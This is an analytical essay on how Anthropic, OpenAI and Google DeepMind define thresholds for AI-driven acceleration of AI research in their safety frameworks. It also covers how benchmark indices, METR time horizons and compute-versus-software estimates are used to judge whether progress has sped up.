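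The April update made "some substantive changes" to this threshold, in the words of the policy's changelog, although Anthropic's website presented it as a clarification that did not significantly change the substance. The update replaced the 2018–2024 baseline with the rate of progress Anthropic would expect "in the absence of significant AI contributions". It also added a condition that automated research or engineering must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more compute or higher general productivity.

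The human-only baseline created a new problem, because under version 3.1 the threshold could be met while progress was slowing down. Suppose models used to gain 16 points a year and now gain 15, but would gain only 7 without AI because good ideas have become scarce. AI has then more than doubled the rate compared with humans alone, even though models gain less each year than they used to.

Anthropic dealt with this case in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. Progress must now be twice as fast as both the rate expected without significant AI contributions, $h$, and the fastest extended rate Anthropic has observed without them, $p$. With $r$ for the current rate, the condition is

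$$r \ge 2 \times \max(h, p)$$

In the example, $r$ is 15, $h$ is 7 and $p$ is at least 16, so the threshold is not met. The comparison with $h$ covers the opposite case, where a company has hired so many people and bought so many chips that humans alone would now make progress much faster than in the past. Doubling the old record is then not enough to meet the threshold.

A footnote defines extended progress as lasting "at least three model generations". Without a minimum length, a single strong release in the past could set a record too high to double. In the earlier example, the fastest quarter ran at 40 points a year, so progress would have to reach 80 points a year. Measured over the whole year, the record is 22 and the threshold is 44. The footnote does not define a generation, so it is unclear whether Opus 4.5, 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, released in quick succession, count as one generation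 or several. The minimum also applies only to the past rate, so the doubling itself does not have to last three generations.

Anthropic strengthened one other condition in July. Version 3.1 required only that continuing the trend "could" lead to even greater acceleration, whereas version 3.4 requires that this seem likely. Anthropic made the change because AI could contribute more each year while other sources of progress weakened by the same amount, keeping the pace steady. According to the changelog, the threshold is meant to capture the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement and "has proven difficult to operationalize".

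The July wording still gives no number for either baseline rate. It also leaves unclear whose progress counts. Version 2.2 referred to the world's most capable model, while version 3.4 refers to "AI aggregate capabilities". METR measured Anthropic's own models. A company can speed up greatly by adopting methods its rivals already use, even if the frontier advances no faster than before.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

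OpenAI's counterpart to Anthropic's policy is its Preparedness Framework. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* quotes the 2023 version, which warned of an AI that "improves itself, which makes the system more capable of more improvements". The April 2025 version turned this concern into two levels. A model reaches the High level if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. This level measures labour, is closest to parallel labour acceleration, and does not require models to improve any faster.

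The Critical level requires either a superhuman AI research scientist or a large speed-up. For the speed-up, a model must cause a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies that the same progress took about 20 weeks in 2024. The faster pace must also last for several months. At four weeks per generation, that means at least three consecutive generations, so a single fast release would not qualify.

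A fivefold speed-up is a much higher threshold than Anthropic's. If software accounts for 60% of progress and compute keeps growing at its old pace, software progress would have to be nearly 8x as fast. If effective compute normally grows 35x a year, which is Anthropic's figure, fivefold progress would multiply it by more than 50 million in a year. The choice of baseline step also matters. If the move from o1 to o3 was unusually large for the time it took, OpenAI's example measures future progress against a faster pace than was typical of 2024.

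Version 3 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) also has two relevant levels. One applies when a model can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at comparable cost. The other applies when developers have used a model to speed up AI development and progress has substantially accelerated, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024. Because twice the rate is only an example, the company could decide that 1.8x is enough or that 2.2x is not. The acceleration must already have happened, so Google DeepMind could reach this level only after progress had been faster for some time.

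Companies revise these documents often, so the table gives the date of each version.

| Version | Quantity | Baseline | Threshold | Duration | Attribution to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.2, May 2025 | Effective compute of the world's most capable model | Average from early 2018 to early 2024 | 2x, or about 1,000x a year | One year, observed or projected | In the threshold's name but not in its test |
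| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | AI progress, open to two readings | 2018–2024 | 2x | One year | A model must be able to produce the speed-up |
| Anthropic 3.1, April 2026 | Aggregate AI capabilities | Rate expected without significant AI contributions | 2x | No minimum | Automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part |
| Anthropic 3.4, July 2026 | Aggregate AI capabilities | That rate, and the fastest extended past rate without such contributions | 2x both | No minimum for the speed-up, three generations for the past rate | As in 3.1, and further acceleration must seem likely |
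| OpenAI High, April 2025 | Help given to researchers | The same researchers in 2024 | A good engineer as assistant for each | No minimum | The model must provide the help |
| OpenAI Critical, April 2025 | Time per generational improvement | 2024 | 5x | Several months | The model must cause the improvement |
| Google DeepMind acceleration level, September 2025 | AI progress | 2020–2024 | Substantial, such as 2x | No minimum | Developers must have used AI to bring it about |

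The rows for Anthropic's version 3.4 and Google DeepMind both contain "2x", but a company could meet one threshold and miss the other by a wide margin because their baselines differ. Anthropic compares progress with its fastest pace before AI contributed much, while Google DeepMind uses a five-year average.

### A baseline that had already moved

The pace of AI progress appears to have risen around 2024, with the arrival of reasoning models, before AI could do much of the research itself. The difference between an average and a record therefore matters more than it would if progress had been steady until AI began to do research. A baseline that ends in 2024 consists mostly of the slower years, so the rise around 2024 already counts toward the threshold.

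Suppose the pace just before AI began to contribute was already 1.5x the 2018–2024 average. On Anthropic's estimate, effective compute would then have been growing about 200x a year instead of 35x. Version 2.2's threshold of about 1,000x would require only a further 1.33x speed-up, while doubling the more recent pace would require growth of about 43,000x a year. If the pace had already doubled by 2025, the condition in version 2.2 would have been met with almost no contribution from AI.

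METR compared the latest progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's overall judgement allows for a speed-up of 1.3x to 3x. If, as supposed above, the comparison period was itself 1.5x as fast as the 2018–2024 average, the central figure of 1.9x becomes almost 2.9x against the older baseline, and the low end becomes nearly 2x. With that baseline, the main remaining disagreement might be about what caused the speed-up.

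An old baseline can be useful. A government that planned its defences in 2023 would want to know that capabilities were arriving twice as fast as it had assumed, whatever the cause. But a milestone meant to detect AI speeding up its own development would, with an older baseline, count gains from other sources as AI's. An attribution condition, such as requiring that AI account for a "substantial" share of the doubling, only partly solves this. If most of the doubling came earlier, the remainder may be too small for anyone to judge its cause.

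Anthropic's July wording goes further, because the fastest extended rate without significant AI contributions can include the faster years. But someone has to decide which years qualify. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic wrote in its August 2026 risk report that it was fairly confident the 2025 speed-up came from factors other than AI, but believed its models had been "a key factor" in the faster trends continuing after that. On this view, at least part of 2025 belongs in the baseline. If Anthropic later concluded that AI had already contributed significantly in 2025, that part would drop out and the baseline rate would fall. Progress could then cross the threshold because Anthropic had changed its assessment of 2025, even if no model had improved.

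A drafter can reduce this risk by naming the last month that counts as free of significant AI contributions and publishing the rate of progress measured up to then. The date will be somewhat arbitrary, but it will be public before anyone uses it to judge whether the milestone has been met.

### Anthropic applies the threshold

According to Zinner, Anthropic's August report put the acceleration below 2x. METR, which reviewed the unredacted version, calculated that Anthropic's private figures implied 1.97x. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. No available measurement can distinguish 1.97x from 2x,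 so the verdict depended on the treatment of uncertainty and on the other conditions.

METR published its wider assessment on 5 November. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, from her reading of the assessment and Anthropic's policy, the threshold appeared to have been crossed. Five days later, Zinner reports, Anthropic amended the prospectus for its planned share sale to state that it had determined the threshold was met. Anthropic based this determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The day before the amendment, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

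These statements are compatible because the policy lets Anthropic "observe or expect" a doubling. Version 2.2 had a similar clause for projected growth. Including expectations makes sense because benchmark scores show a faster pace only after the research behind it has been done, so a company that waits for a full year of results sets its safeguards too late.

But the clause has no time limit and no required level of confidence. A company that expects AI to double the pace of progress in 2030 could claim to have met the threshold today, and one that expects it next year could delay the claim until it was more certain. Zinner notes that the filing doesn't identify the future models, the size of the expected acceleration or its date. Anthropic had redacted its forecasts for future models, so METR could not discuss them. A milestone that counts expectations should specify both a time limit and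 a level of confidence, for example by requiring at least a 50% probability that progress over the next twelve months will be twice as fast as the baseline.

The consequences of meeting the threshold have changed along with its definition. Under version 2.2, Anthropic would have needed, at minimum, security against state-level attackers. Under version 3.4, it plans to log and analyse all critical AI development activity and to run ambitious security projects. It recommends stricter measures to the industry but won't commit to adopting them alone. It does commit to delaying development in some circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead and can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a report on where the company stands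 against its policy. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic is considering another update to the policy to preserve human control over the development of frontier models.

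## Measuring whether overall progress has sped up

The usual way to measure the pace of AI progress is to choose a measure of capability, plot each record-setting model's score against its release date, and fit a straight line, whose slope is the pace. The analyst then tests whether two lines with different slopes fit the points better than one. If they do, the speed-up is the later slope divided by the earlier one. The result depends heavily on the measure chosen, which models are included, and where the second line begins.

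### Building a capability index

A single benchmark is a poor measure of pace because its scores can't go below 0% or above 100%. Weak models all score near the bottom and strong ones near the top, so scores climb quickly only in between. Epoch AI's method, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes, is to estimate one capability number per model from many overlapping benchmarks. It assumes that the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ follows an S-shaped curve:

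$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

$C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ sets how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A fitting program looks for the values that best reproduce all the known scores, which in the original paper were 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. If models A and B share an easy benchmark, and B and C share a hard one, the fit can place A and C on one scale even if they have no benchmark in common.

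Suppose a company releases models A, B and C a year apart, and capability rises by the same amount each time. With $\alpha_b = 1$ and steps of 2.2 units, the formula gives these scores:

| Benchmark | Model A | Model B | Model C | Second year's gain relative to the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50% | 90% | 99% | 0.2x |
| Medium | 10% | 50% | 90% | 1x |
| Hard | 1% | 10% | 50% | Over 4x |

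The index correctly shows that progress came in equal steps. Progress would appear to have nearly stopped if measured only by the easy benchmark, or to have accelerated dramatically if measured only by the hard one.

It is least reliable for the strongest models, the ones that matter for measuring a speed-up. On the curve above, going from 97% to 99% implies about fourteen times as much capability growth as going from 50% to 52%, so a few mislabelled questions can greatly change a top model's estimated capability. The fit also tends to overestimate the difficulty of very hard benchmarks, because nearly every model scores close to zero on them.

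A single capability number also hides that a model can be better at some kinds of task than others. The Rosetta Stone paper found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified than its capability number predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which tests the use of images. An index with more coding in it would therefore rate Anthropic's models higher, and would show them speeding up if coding had improved fastest.

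### Fitting a time horizon

METR's time horizon relies on tasks of known length. METR times skilled people on each task, runs a model on the same tasks, and fits an S-shaped curve to the model's chance of success:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

Here $t$ is the time the task takes a person, $h$ is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and $\beta$ sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 14 hours at 50% success and one hour at 80%. A curve through those two points implies that the model would complete 37% of tasks that take a person 40 hours.

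The success rate used to measure time horizons can affect whether progress appears to have sped up. Todd reads Opus 4.6's time horizon as slightly above the trend at 50% success, but on or slightly below it at 80%. A milestone that uses time horizons should fix one success rate in advance.

In January 2026, METR put the doubling time of the 50% horizon at 89 days for models since 2024, and at about 196 days for the whole series since 2019. Progress since 2024 has been about 2.2x as fast as the long-run average. This ratio understates the speed-up, because the long-run average includes the recent fast years. In June, Anthropic estimated a slower pace, with a doubling roughly every four months.

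METR also warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Todd says the longest takes a person about 30 hours, and estimates from other benchmarks that the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview was around 40 hours. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview two months after Opus 4.6, long enough for 0.7 doublings at the trend since 2024. If the true horizon was 20 hours, it had grown from Todd's 14 hours for Opus 4.6 by only half a doubling, slower than the trend. If it was 40 hours, it had grown by one and a half doublings, more than twice as fast as the trend. METR's current tasks can't reliably distinguish between these two cases.

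### "Twice as fast" on which scale?

Suppose the time horizon starts at one hour and doubles every six months. It reaches 4 hours after one year and 16 hours after two, a gain of 3 hours in the first year and 12 in the second. Measured in hours gained per year, progress has become four times as fast, even though the horizon still doubles twice a year. Any steady rise on a logarithmic scale is an acceleration on a linear one, so a milestone defined as twice as many hours gained per year would eventually be met without any change in the trend.

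Index points are harder to interpret because they have no natural unit. The formula for benchmark scores gives the same predictions if every capability and difficulty rises by the same amount, or if they all double while every $\alpha_b$ halves, so Epoch AI has to fix the scale by convention. The Rosetta Stone paper gives the WinoGrande benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which puts GPT-5 at 2.65. The published index uses a newer scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The paper's estimate that frontier models improved by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67) comes to about 13 points a year on the newer scale. Converting between these scales can't change a speed-up, because it multiplies the early and late rates of progress by the same number.

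Whether progress appears to have sped up depends on the index's scale. One could replace each model's capability number with its exponential and adjust the formula to match. The new index would rank every model in the same order and predict the same scores, so the data can't rule it out, but steady progress on the original index would appear as exponential growth on the new one. Equal steps on the original index are equal only in the sense that each adds the same amount to the log-odds of success on a given benchmark.

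Evidence from outside the index gives this convention some support. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of METR's time horizon ($R^2 = 0.85$). On that line, a model's time horizon doubles about every 4.5 points. If progress on the index doubles in pace, log time horizon should therefore also grow roughly twice as fast, at least while METR's tasks are hard enough to check this.

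### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

Epoch AI's April 2026 study of whether capabilities had accelerated used four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index Epoch built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another it built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models solve by writing code.

Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, ranging from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date. A flexible curve nearly always fits past data better than a line, so a better fit is only weak evidence that progress is speeding up. Epoch AI therefore judged the curves by their predictions. It fitted each curve to the models released up to a certain date, measured its prediction error over the following six months, then added the next model and repeated the test. It also checked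 whether dropping observations changed which curve performed best.

On the first three measures, the best predictions came from fitting two separate lines, one for reasoning models, which arrived in 2024, and one for all other models. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved faster. An earlier analysis of Epoch AI's index placed the break in April 2024, with growth about 90% faster afterwards.

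Several upward-bending curves predicted almost as well as the two lines, so Epoch AI couldn't determine a precise growth rate. The difference matters for a milestone because the two lines imply that progress sped up once and then held a steady pace, while the curves imply that it is still speeding up. The study is therefore consistent with next year's progress being either as fast as this year's or much faster.

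On WeirdML V2, a single straight line gave the best predictions. Epoch AI suggests that this benchmark is more restrictive than most, since models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and that companies haven't focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a real break in the trend.

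The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Companies have targeted these areas, and automatic checking makes them well suited to reinforcement learning. Work that is harder to check may have sped up less. A milestone for overall progress should therefore include at least one measure outside programming and mathematics, even if its scores are noisier.

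The finding doesn't seem to depend on how Epoch AI chose its models. It reached the same broad conclusions when it repeated the analysis with record-setting models only, with all the main numbered releases from three companies, and with two kinds of daily series. One of the daily series draws a line between successive records, so that a company can't appear to progress faster merely by releasing models more often.

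The public index has shown no second break since then. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated the index's slope at about 14 points a year over the previous two years, close to the 15 it had calculated from data up to the end of 2025.

### The Mythos Preview jump

Anthropic's *System Card* for Mythos Preview (April 2026), which reports the company's tests of the model, gave a different impression, based on an in-house version of Epoch AI's index. This version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores aren't comparable with the public ones. To look for an acceleration, Anthropic takes the best-scoring configuration of each of its own models, keeps only those that set a new record, and fits one line before a chosen model and another after it. Anthropic tried the break at each of the three models before Mythos Preview and found speed-ups from 1.86x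 to about 4.3x.

| Break placed at | Slope before (points a year) | Slope after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86x |
| Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28x |

The slope before the break is nearly the same in both rows. The slope after it more than doubles when the break is one model later, because the second period then contains only Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released two months apart. Anthropic's threshold of 2x lies between the two results, so on this evidence alone, the answer to whether progress had doubled would have depended on where the break was placed.

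A model's distance above the old trend is a steadier measure than a new slope, which would have to be estimated from two models. In its system card for Opus 4.7, Anthropic fitted a line through its record-setting models up to Opus 4.6, with a slope of 13.6 points a year, and found Mythos Preview 5.8 points above it. Mythos Preview therefore arrived about five months ahead of the trend, though that figure is still uncertain.

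Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on 16 April, nine days after it announced Mythos Preview. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reported that Anthropic conceded Opus 4.7 was the weaker model. Opus 4.7 was only 1.0 point above the old trend, or less than a month early. This didn't lower the measured speed-up, because Anthropic leaves out models that don't set a record. Opus 4.8 followed on 28 May and was also on the old trend. Anthropic again found that the new model did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview.

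If Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview secret, outsiders would have seen Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 continue along the same line and had no reason to suspect an acceleration. But the Opus models don't show that Mythos Preview was a measurement error. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, thezvi attributes Mythos Preview's lead to its greater size, and Todd infers from its price, about five times higher, that it may be about five times larger. If so, Anthropic's chart combines two classes of model, and part of the jump comes from adding a larger class, which a company can do occasionally but not every two months.

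Outside estimates placed Mythos Preview about on trend on Epoch AI's public index. As a reader of Todd's post pointed out, these estimates convert Anthropic's own scores to the public scale, so they are not a separate measurement. The estimates and Anthropic's own results can both be right. Todd notes that Anthropic's models had been behind on the public index, so Mythos Preview may have let the company catch up with its rivals. That would appear as an acceleration on a chart of Anthropic's models, but as a continuation of the trend on a chart of the world's best models.

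Todd also passes on a claim that Anthropic had anchored its scale to the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which would make all its scores too high. Such an error would affect comparisons with other companies' models but not the slope ratios, which depend only on the gaps between Anthropic's own scores.

### A single jump or a faster pace

Later models can show whether Mythos Preview was a single jump or the start of faster progress. If it was a single jump, they would stay the same distance above the old trend line. If the pace has doubled from 14 points a year to 28, the distance would grow by 14 points a year, or a little over one point a month.

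Anthropic released Opus 5 in July 2026, and its *System Card* (2026) gives the model 162.1 points (95% interval 158.0 to 167.3). Opus 5 was the first Opus model above the old trend, at about the level of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic saw no further change of slope but called the picture inconclusive. By September it was more confident. In its card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that the model was about as far above the old line as its other recent Mythos models, and concluded that the jump at Mythos Preview looked like "a one-time event" that had raised the whole trend line.

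METR's later estimate of 1.9x, which includes newer internal models, points towards a lasting acceleration. Anthropic's September reading was reasonable for the models in its card. But even if the pace had doubled, the distance from the old trend line would have grown by only about six points between April and September, and the interval for Opus 5 is more than nine points wide. Several models together can reveal a smaller change than one model can, if their errors are partly independent.

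The scores also change after publication. Anthropic recalculates the whole index whenever it adds benchmarks or models:

| Model | Score in the July card | Score in the September card |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 161.3 | 159.5 |
| Opus 5 | 162.1 | 160.7 |
| Mythos 5.1 | Not yet released | 162.0 |

Mythos 5's score fell by 1.8 points between editions of the index, although the model had not changed. That is nearly seven weeks of progress at the usual pace. Comparing Opus 5's July score with Mythos 5.1's September score would show a slight decline, but in the September edition Mythos 5.1 is 1.3 points ahead of Opus 5. Measurements of pace should therefore use scores from a single edition, and a milestone should specify which one.

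The slope calculation also needs a rule for tied scores. In July, Opus 5 had nominally the highest score, but Anthropic left it out of the calculation as a non-frontier model because its score was statistically indistinguishable from Mythos 5's. The September card calls Opus 5 "our previous frontier". With so few record-setting models, including or excluding one can noticeably change the slope.

### How many models a slope needs

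The precision of a slope depends on the number of models and on how far apart their dates are. If models typically land $s$ points above or below the line, the standard error of the slope is

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{\sum_i (t_i - \bar{t})^2}}$$

where $t_i$ is the release date of model $i$ in years and $\bar{t}$ is the average date. For evenly spaced models and $s = 2$, an assumption roughly in line with Anthropic's intervals, this gives:

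| Models | Period covered | Standard error of the slope (points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 months | 17 |
| 3 | 4.5 months | 7.5 |
| 5 | 1 year | 2.5 |
| 9 | 2 years | 1.0 |

Scores from two models released two months apart aren't enough to distinguish progress of 14 points a year from 28, or from zero. Scores from five models over a year are easily enough to distinguish a doubling from no change, but they leave a margin of roughly ±0.35x around the speed-up, which is too wide to separate 2x from 1.7x. The true margin is wider still, because the old slope is also uncertain and models from one company share data and methods. A drafter who wants an answer within a few months will have to accept a large risk of error or use other evidence alongside the index.

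The analyst should also choose the break before seeing the results. If the analyst can try a break at every recent model and then pick one, random variation will often produce a large ratio. Anthropic avoided this by reporting the range of ratios. It also recalculated the index as of each earlier release, using only the data available then, to check whether every new model had looked like an acceleration at the time. A milestone could require the same check, since a method that would have shown a speed-up three times in the past two years deserves little trust when it shows another.

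The choice of date matters most when models are close together. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. At the old pace, scores rose about 1.6 points in six weeks. If Anthropic normally waited only two weeks, plotting models by announcement date would make Mythos Preview look about one point less advanced for its time than it was. A long wait can have the opposite effect if the company uses it to improve the model. thezvi suspects that Anthropic evaluated Mythos Preview after a longer delay than it did its other models. The date of first internal use is better for judging how fast a company's research is moving, and the public release date is better for judging how soon new capabilities reach the world. Either works if the analyst uses it for every model.

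However, companies usually keep the first internal use of a model secret, and they keep some models secret too. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered two that the company says it has no plans to release. If a company holds back its best models for safety reasons, the public trend can flatten while research inside the company speeds up. A milestone that relies on public scores may then show the speed-up months late or miss it. To prevent this, the drafter could require companies to give an outside evaluator the score of every model that sets a new record and the date it was first used internally, whether or not they plan to release it.

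## Separating software progress from added compute

A capability index can rise faster because developers have found better methods or because they have trained their models with more compute. A milestone for software progress should count only the gains from better methods, which requires subtracting the contribution of added compute. Analysts have tried to do this with public data on past models, and most of their estimates of the yearly gain from software fall between 2x and 60x.

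### Two ways to take compute out

Suppose we plot capability against training compute, with compute on a logarithmic horizontal axis. Models built with last year's methods lie on a rising line, since more compute brings more capability. Models built with this year's methods lie on a second line, above and to the left of the first. The horizontal gap between the lines shows how much compute the new methods save at a fixed capability, and the vertical gap shows how much capability they add at fixed compute.

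Suppose every tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points on an index, and last year's methods scored 100 with $10^{24}$ operations. This year's methods need only a quarter of that compute to score 100. Quadrupling compute adds 6 points, so this year's methods would score 106 with the full $10^{24}$ operations. If a company also quadruples the compute for its next model, that model scores 112. Software and compute have each contributed 6 points, but nobody could work out that split from the scores of 100 and 112 alone.

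The first method measures the horizontal gap. An analyst picks a capability level, finds successive models that reached it with less compute, and fits a line through them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* applied this method to ten narrow bands of capability. The compute needed fell by 2x to 400x a year, with a median of about 10x. Each line is based on few models, so one unusual pair can badly distort it. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, software would improve $5^{12}$-fold, or 244 million times, in a year. The two companies had probably differed in efficiency all along.

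The second method measures the vertical gap by comparing models from different dates that used about the same compute. In the same paper, capability at fixed compute rose by 0.1 to 1.6 units a year, with a median of about 0.4, while the frontier as a whole rose by 0.55 units a year.

Anyone who knows the slope of the lines can convert one gap into the other, and the paper's main estimate does so. It writes capability $C$ as

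$$C = k \ln F + b$$

where $F$ is training compute, $k$ is the slope and $b$ is the quality of the software. If $b$ rises by $\Delta b$ in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of $e^{\Delta b/k}$. To find $k$, the paper used families of models that a developer had trained with one recipe at several sizes. The average slope was 0.168, and $b$ rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models, which gives a software gain of about 6x a year. For compute to supply the rest of the 0.55 units, it would have to grow about 4.5x a year, which is close to the actual trend.

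The weak point is the slope, which comes from twelve models in three generations of Meta's Llama family. A steeper slope means that more of the progress is attributed to compute and less to software. Llama 2 has a slope of 0.20, which implies software progress of 4x a year, while Llama 3.1 has a slope of 0.12, which implies 20x. Estimating the slope from all models with known compute gives only 2.7x a year. That figure is probably too low, because later models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so the slope includes some of the software progress. Fitting compute and release date together in an ordinary regression gives 20x. All these rates come from the same collection of benchmark scores.

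### From 2x to 60x a year

Many analyses have relied on an older estimate of about 3x a year from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). They fitted a statistical model to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023, judged by how well they predict text, and found a total gain of about 22,000x. The estimate leaves out post-training and assumes that all developers have equally good software at any given time, an assumption Epoch AI calls clearly false.

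*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* gets a similar figure, 3.5x a year, from METR's time horizons. With rounded numbers, a time horizon that doubles every seven months grows 3.3x a year. Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, doubling training compute raised the horizon about 1.37x, so growth of 3.3x would take about 14 times as much effective compute. If training compute grew 4x, software must account for the remaining 3.4x. The paper's 95% interval runs from about 2x to 37x, and the 1.37x estimate comes from only those two families.

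The result is very sensitive to how fast the horizon grows. If the horizon doubles every four months instead of seven, the same calculation gives software progress of 24x a year. Estimates may therefore disagree partly because software progress was faster in some periods than in others. But neither family consists of reasoning models, so the slope may no longer apply to the recent reasoning models that produced the faster trend.

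Epoch AI also lists a much higher estimate by Scher (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Scher measured how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability fell between 2023 and 2025. The median across capability levels was 16x a year, and a weighted average was nearly 60x. Scher's overall guess was 20x, with an 80% range from 2x to 200x.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, is at the other extreme. It attributes most of the gain in core algorithms to two one-off improvements and estimates the rest at about 1.3x a year. Its author admits to having no experience training language models.

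| Source | Yearly gain | Data and method | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | About 3x | Statistical model of language models from 2012–2023 | Text prediction, without post-training |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 3.5x (2–37x) | METR's time horizons, with the slope from two model families | Software tasks, including some post-training |
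| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6x (1–50x) | Combined benchmark scores, with the slope from three model families | Frontier models, without known distillation |
| Scher | 16–60x | Least compute needed to reach each capability level, 2023–2025 | Catching up, including distillation |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.1x | Small experiments extrapolated to the compute of 2023 | Mostly network design, 2012–2023 |
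| *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* | About 1.3x | Informal review of known innovations since 2018 | Core algorithms other than the two largest improvements |

These rates don't all describe the same thing, so averaging them would make little sense.

### Innovations that need scale

The two lines on the chart were parallel, but the line for the new methods is steeper if those methods help more in larger runs, as the transformer seems to. For example, the lines could meet at 60 points and $10^{20}$ operations, with each tenfold increase in compute adding 10 points with the old methods and 12 with the new ones.

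| Training compute | Old methods | New methods | Compute saved in matching the old score | Extra compute the old methods need to match the new score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{24}$ | 100 | 108 | 4.6x | 6.3x |
| $10^{26}$ | 120 | 132 | 10x | 16x |

The saving more than doubles between the two rows without any further invention. The last two columns also show different quantities, which *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* points out people often treat as one. METR's forecasting pilot used the extra compute that the old methods would need, whereas most published estimates use the compute saved.

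*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* presents evidence that most of the historical gain depended on scale. Its experiments removed innovations from a small modern transformer and measured how much more compute the model needed without them. Most innovations reduced the compute needed by less than 2x each. All of them together, including the change from LSTMs to the transformer, reduced it by 7.9x. Multiplying their separate effects would have given 21.7x, but both figures are far below the historical gain of 22,000x.

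The paper then extrapolated to the larger training runs of 2023. At that scale, the move from LSTMs to early transformers produced a 352x gain. The change from Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling, which corrected the rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data, contributed a further factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the 3,360x total gain the paper could reconstruct. A developer limited to $10^{16}$ operations might have gained only about 20x over a decade, less than hardware improved in that time.

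The measured rate can also depend on the old method chosen for comparison. One example is a series of increasingly large transformers that all use mixture-of-experts, a design in which only part of the network processes each piece of text. Their efficiency advantage over ordinary transformers stays at 2x, but their advantage over LSTMs grows 63% a year. A milestone that uses a very old method as its reference could count this growth as new software progress every year.

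The February essay draws the stronger conclusion that improvements to the core learning algorithm, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, have probably added less than 10x since 2018. This estimate excludes better data, post-training and the techniques that let models handle long texts, all of which the author considers important.

The essay also disputes Amodei's 2025 estimate that the current gain is perhaps 4x a year. At that rate, seven years would bring a 16,000x gain, which the author finds hard to believe, though Amodei was describing the present rate and thought progress had sped up. The author suspects that some gains are counted twice, as both software and compute. Suppose a company expands its cluster, and the share of the chips' capacity it can use falls from 60% to 40%. Engineers then bring it back to 60%. The company might record a 1.5x software gain, while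 an analyst who counts chips has already recorded the same gain as added compute. A milestone can avoid this by measuring compute as the number of operations a training run actually performed.

One commenter on the essay listed many techniques in recent Chinese models that the experiments had not tested. One of these, a training method called Muon, might be worth 2x by itself. A contributor to the paper replied that these innovations came after the period it studied, which ends in the first half of 2023. The account of a few one-off improvements is therefore more convincing as history than as an estimate of today's rate.

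### How much comes from data

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. At Epoch AI's best guess of 10x a year, software would have improved about a millionfold over that time, which is hard to explain by the differences between the two models' algorithms. Better data may explain part of it. Developers used to train on barely filtered web text, and they now select, rewrite and generate text to teach models the abilities they want.

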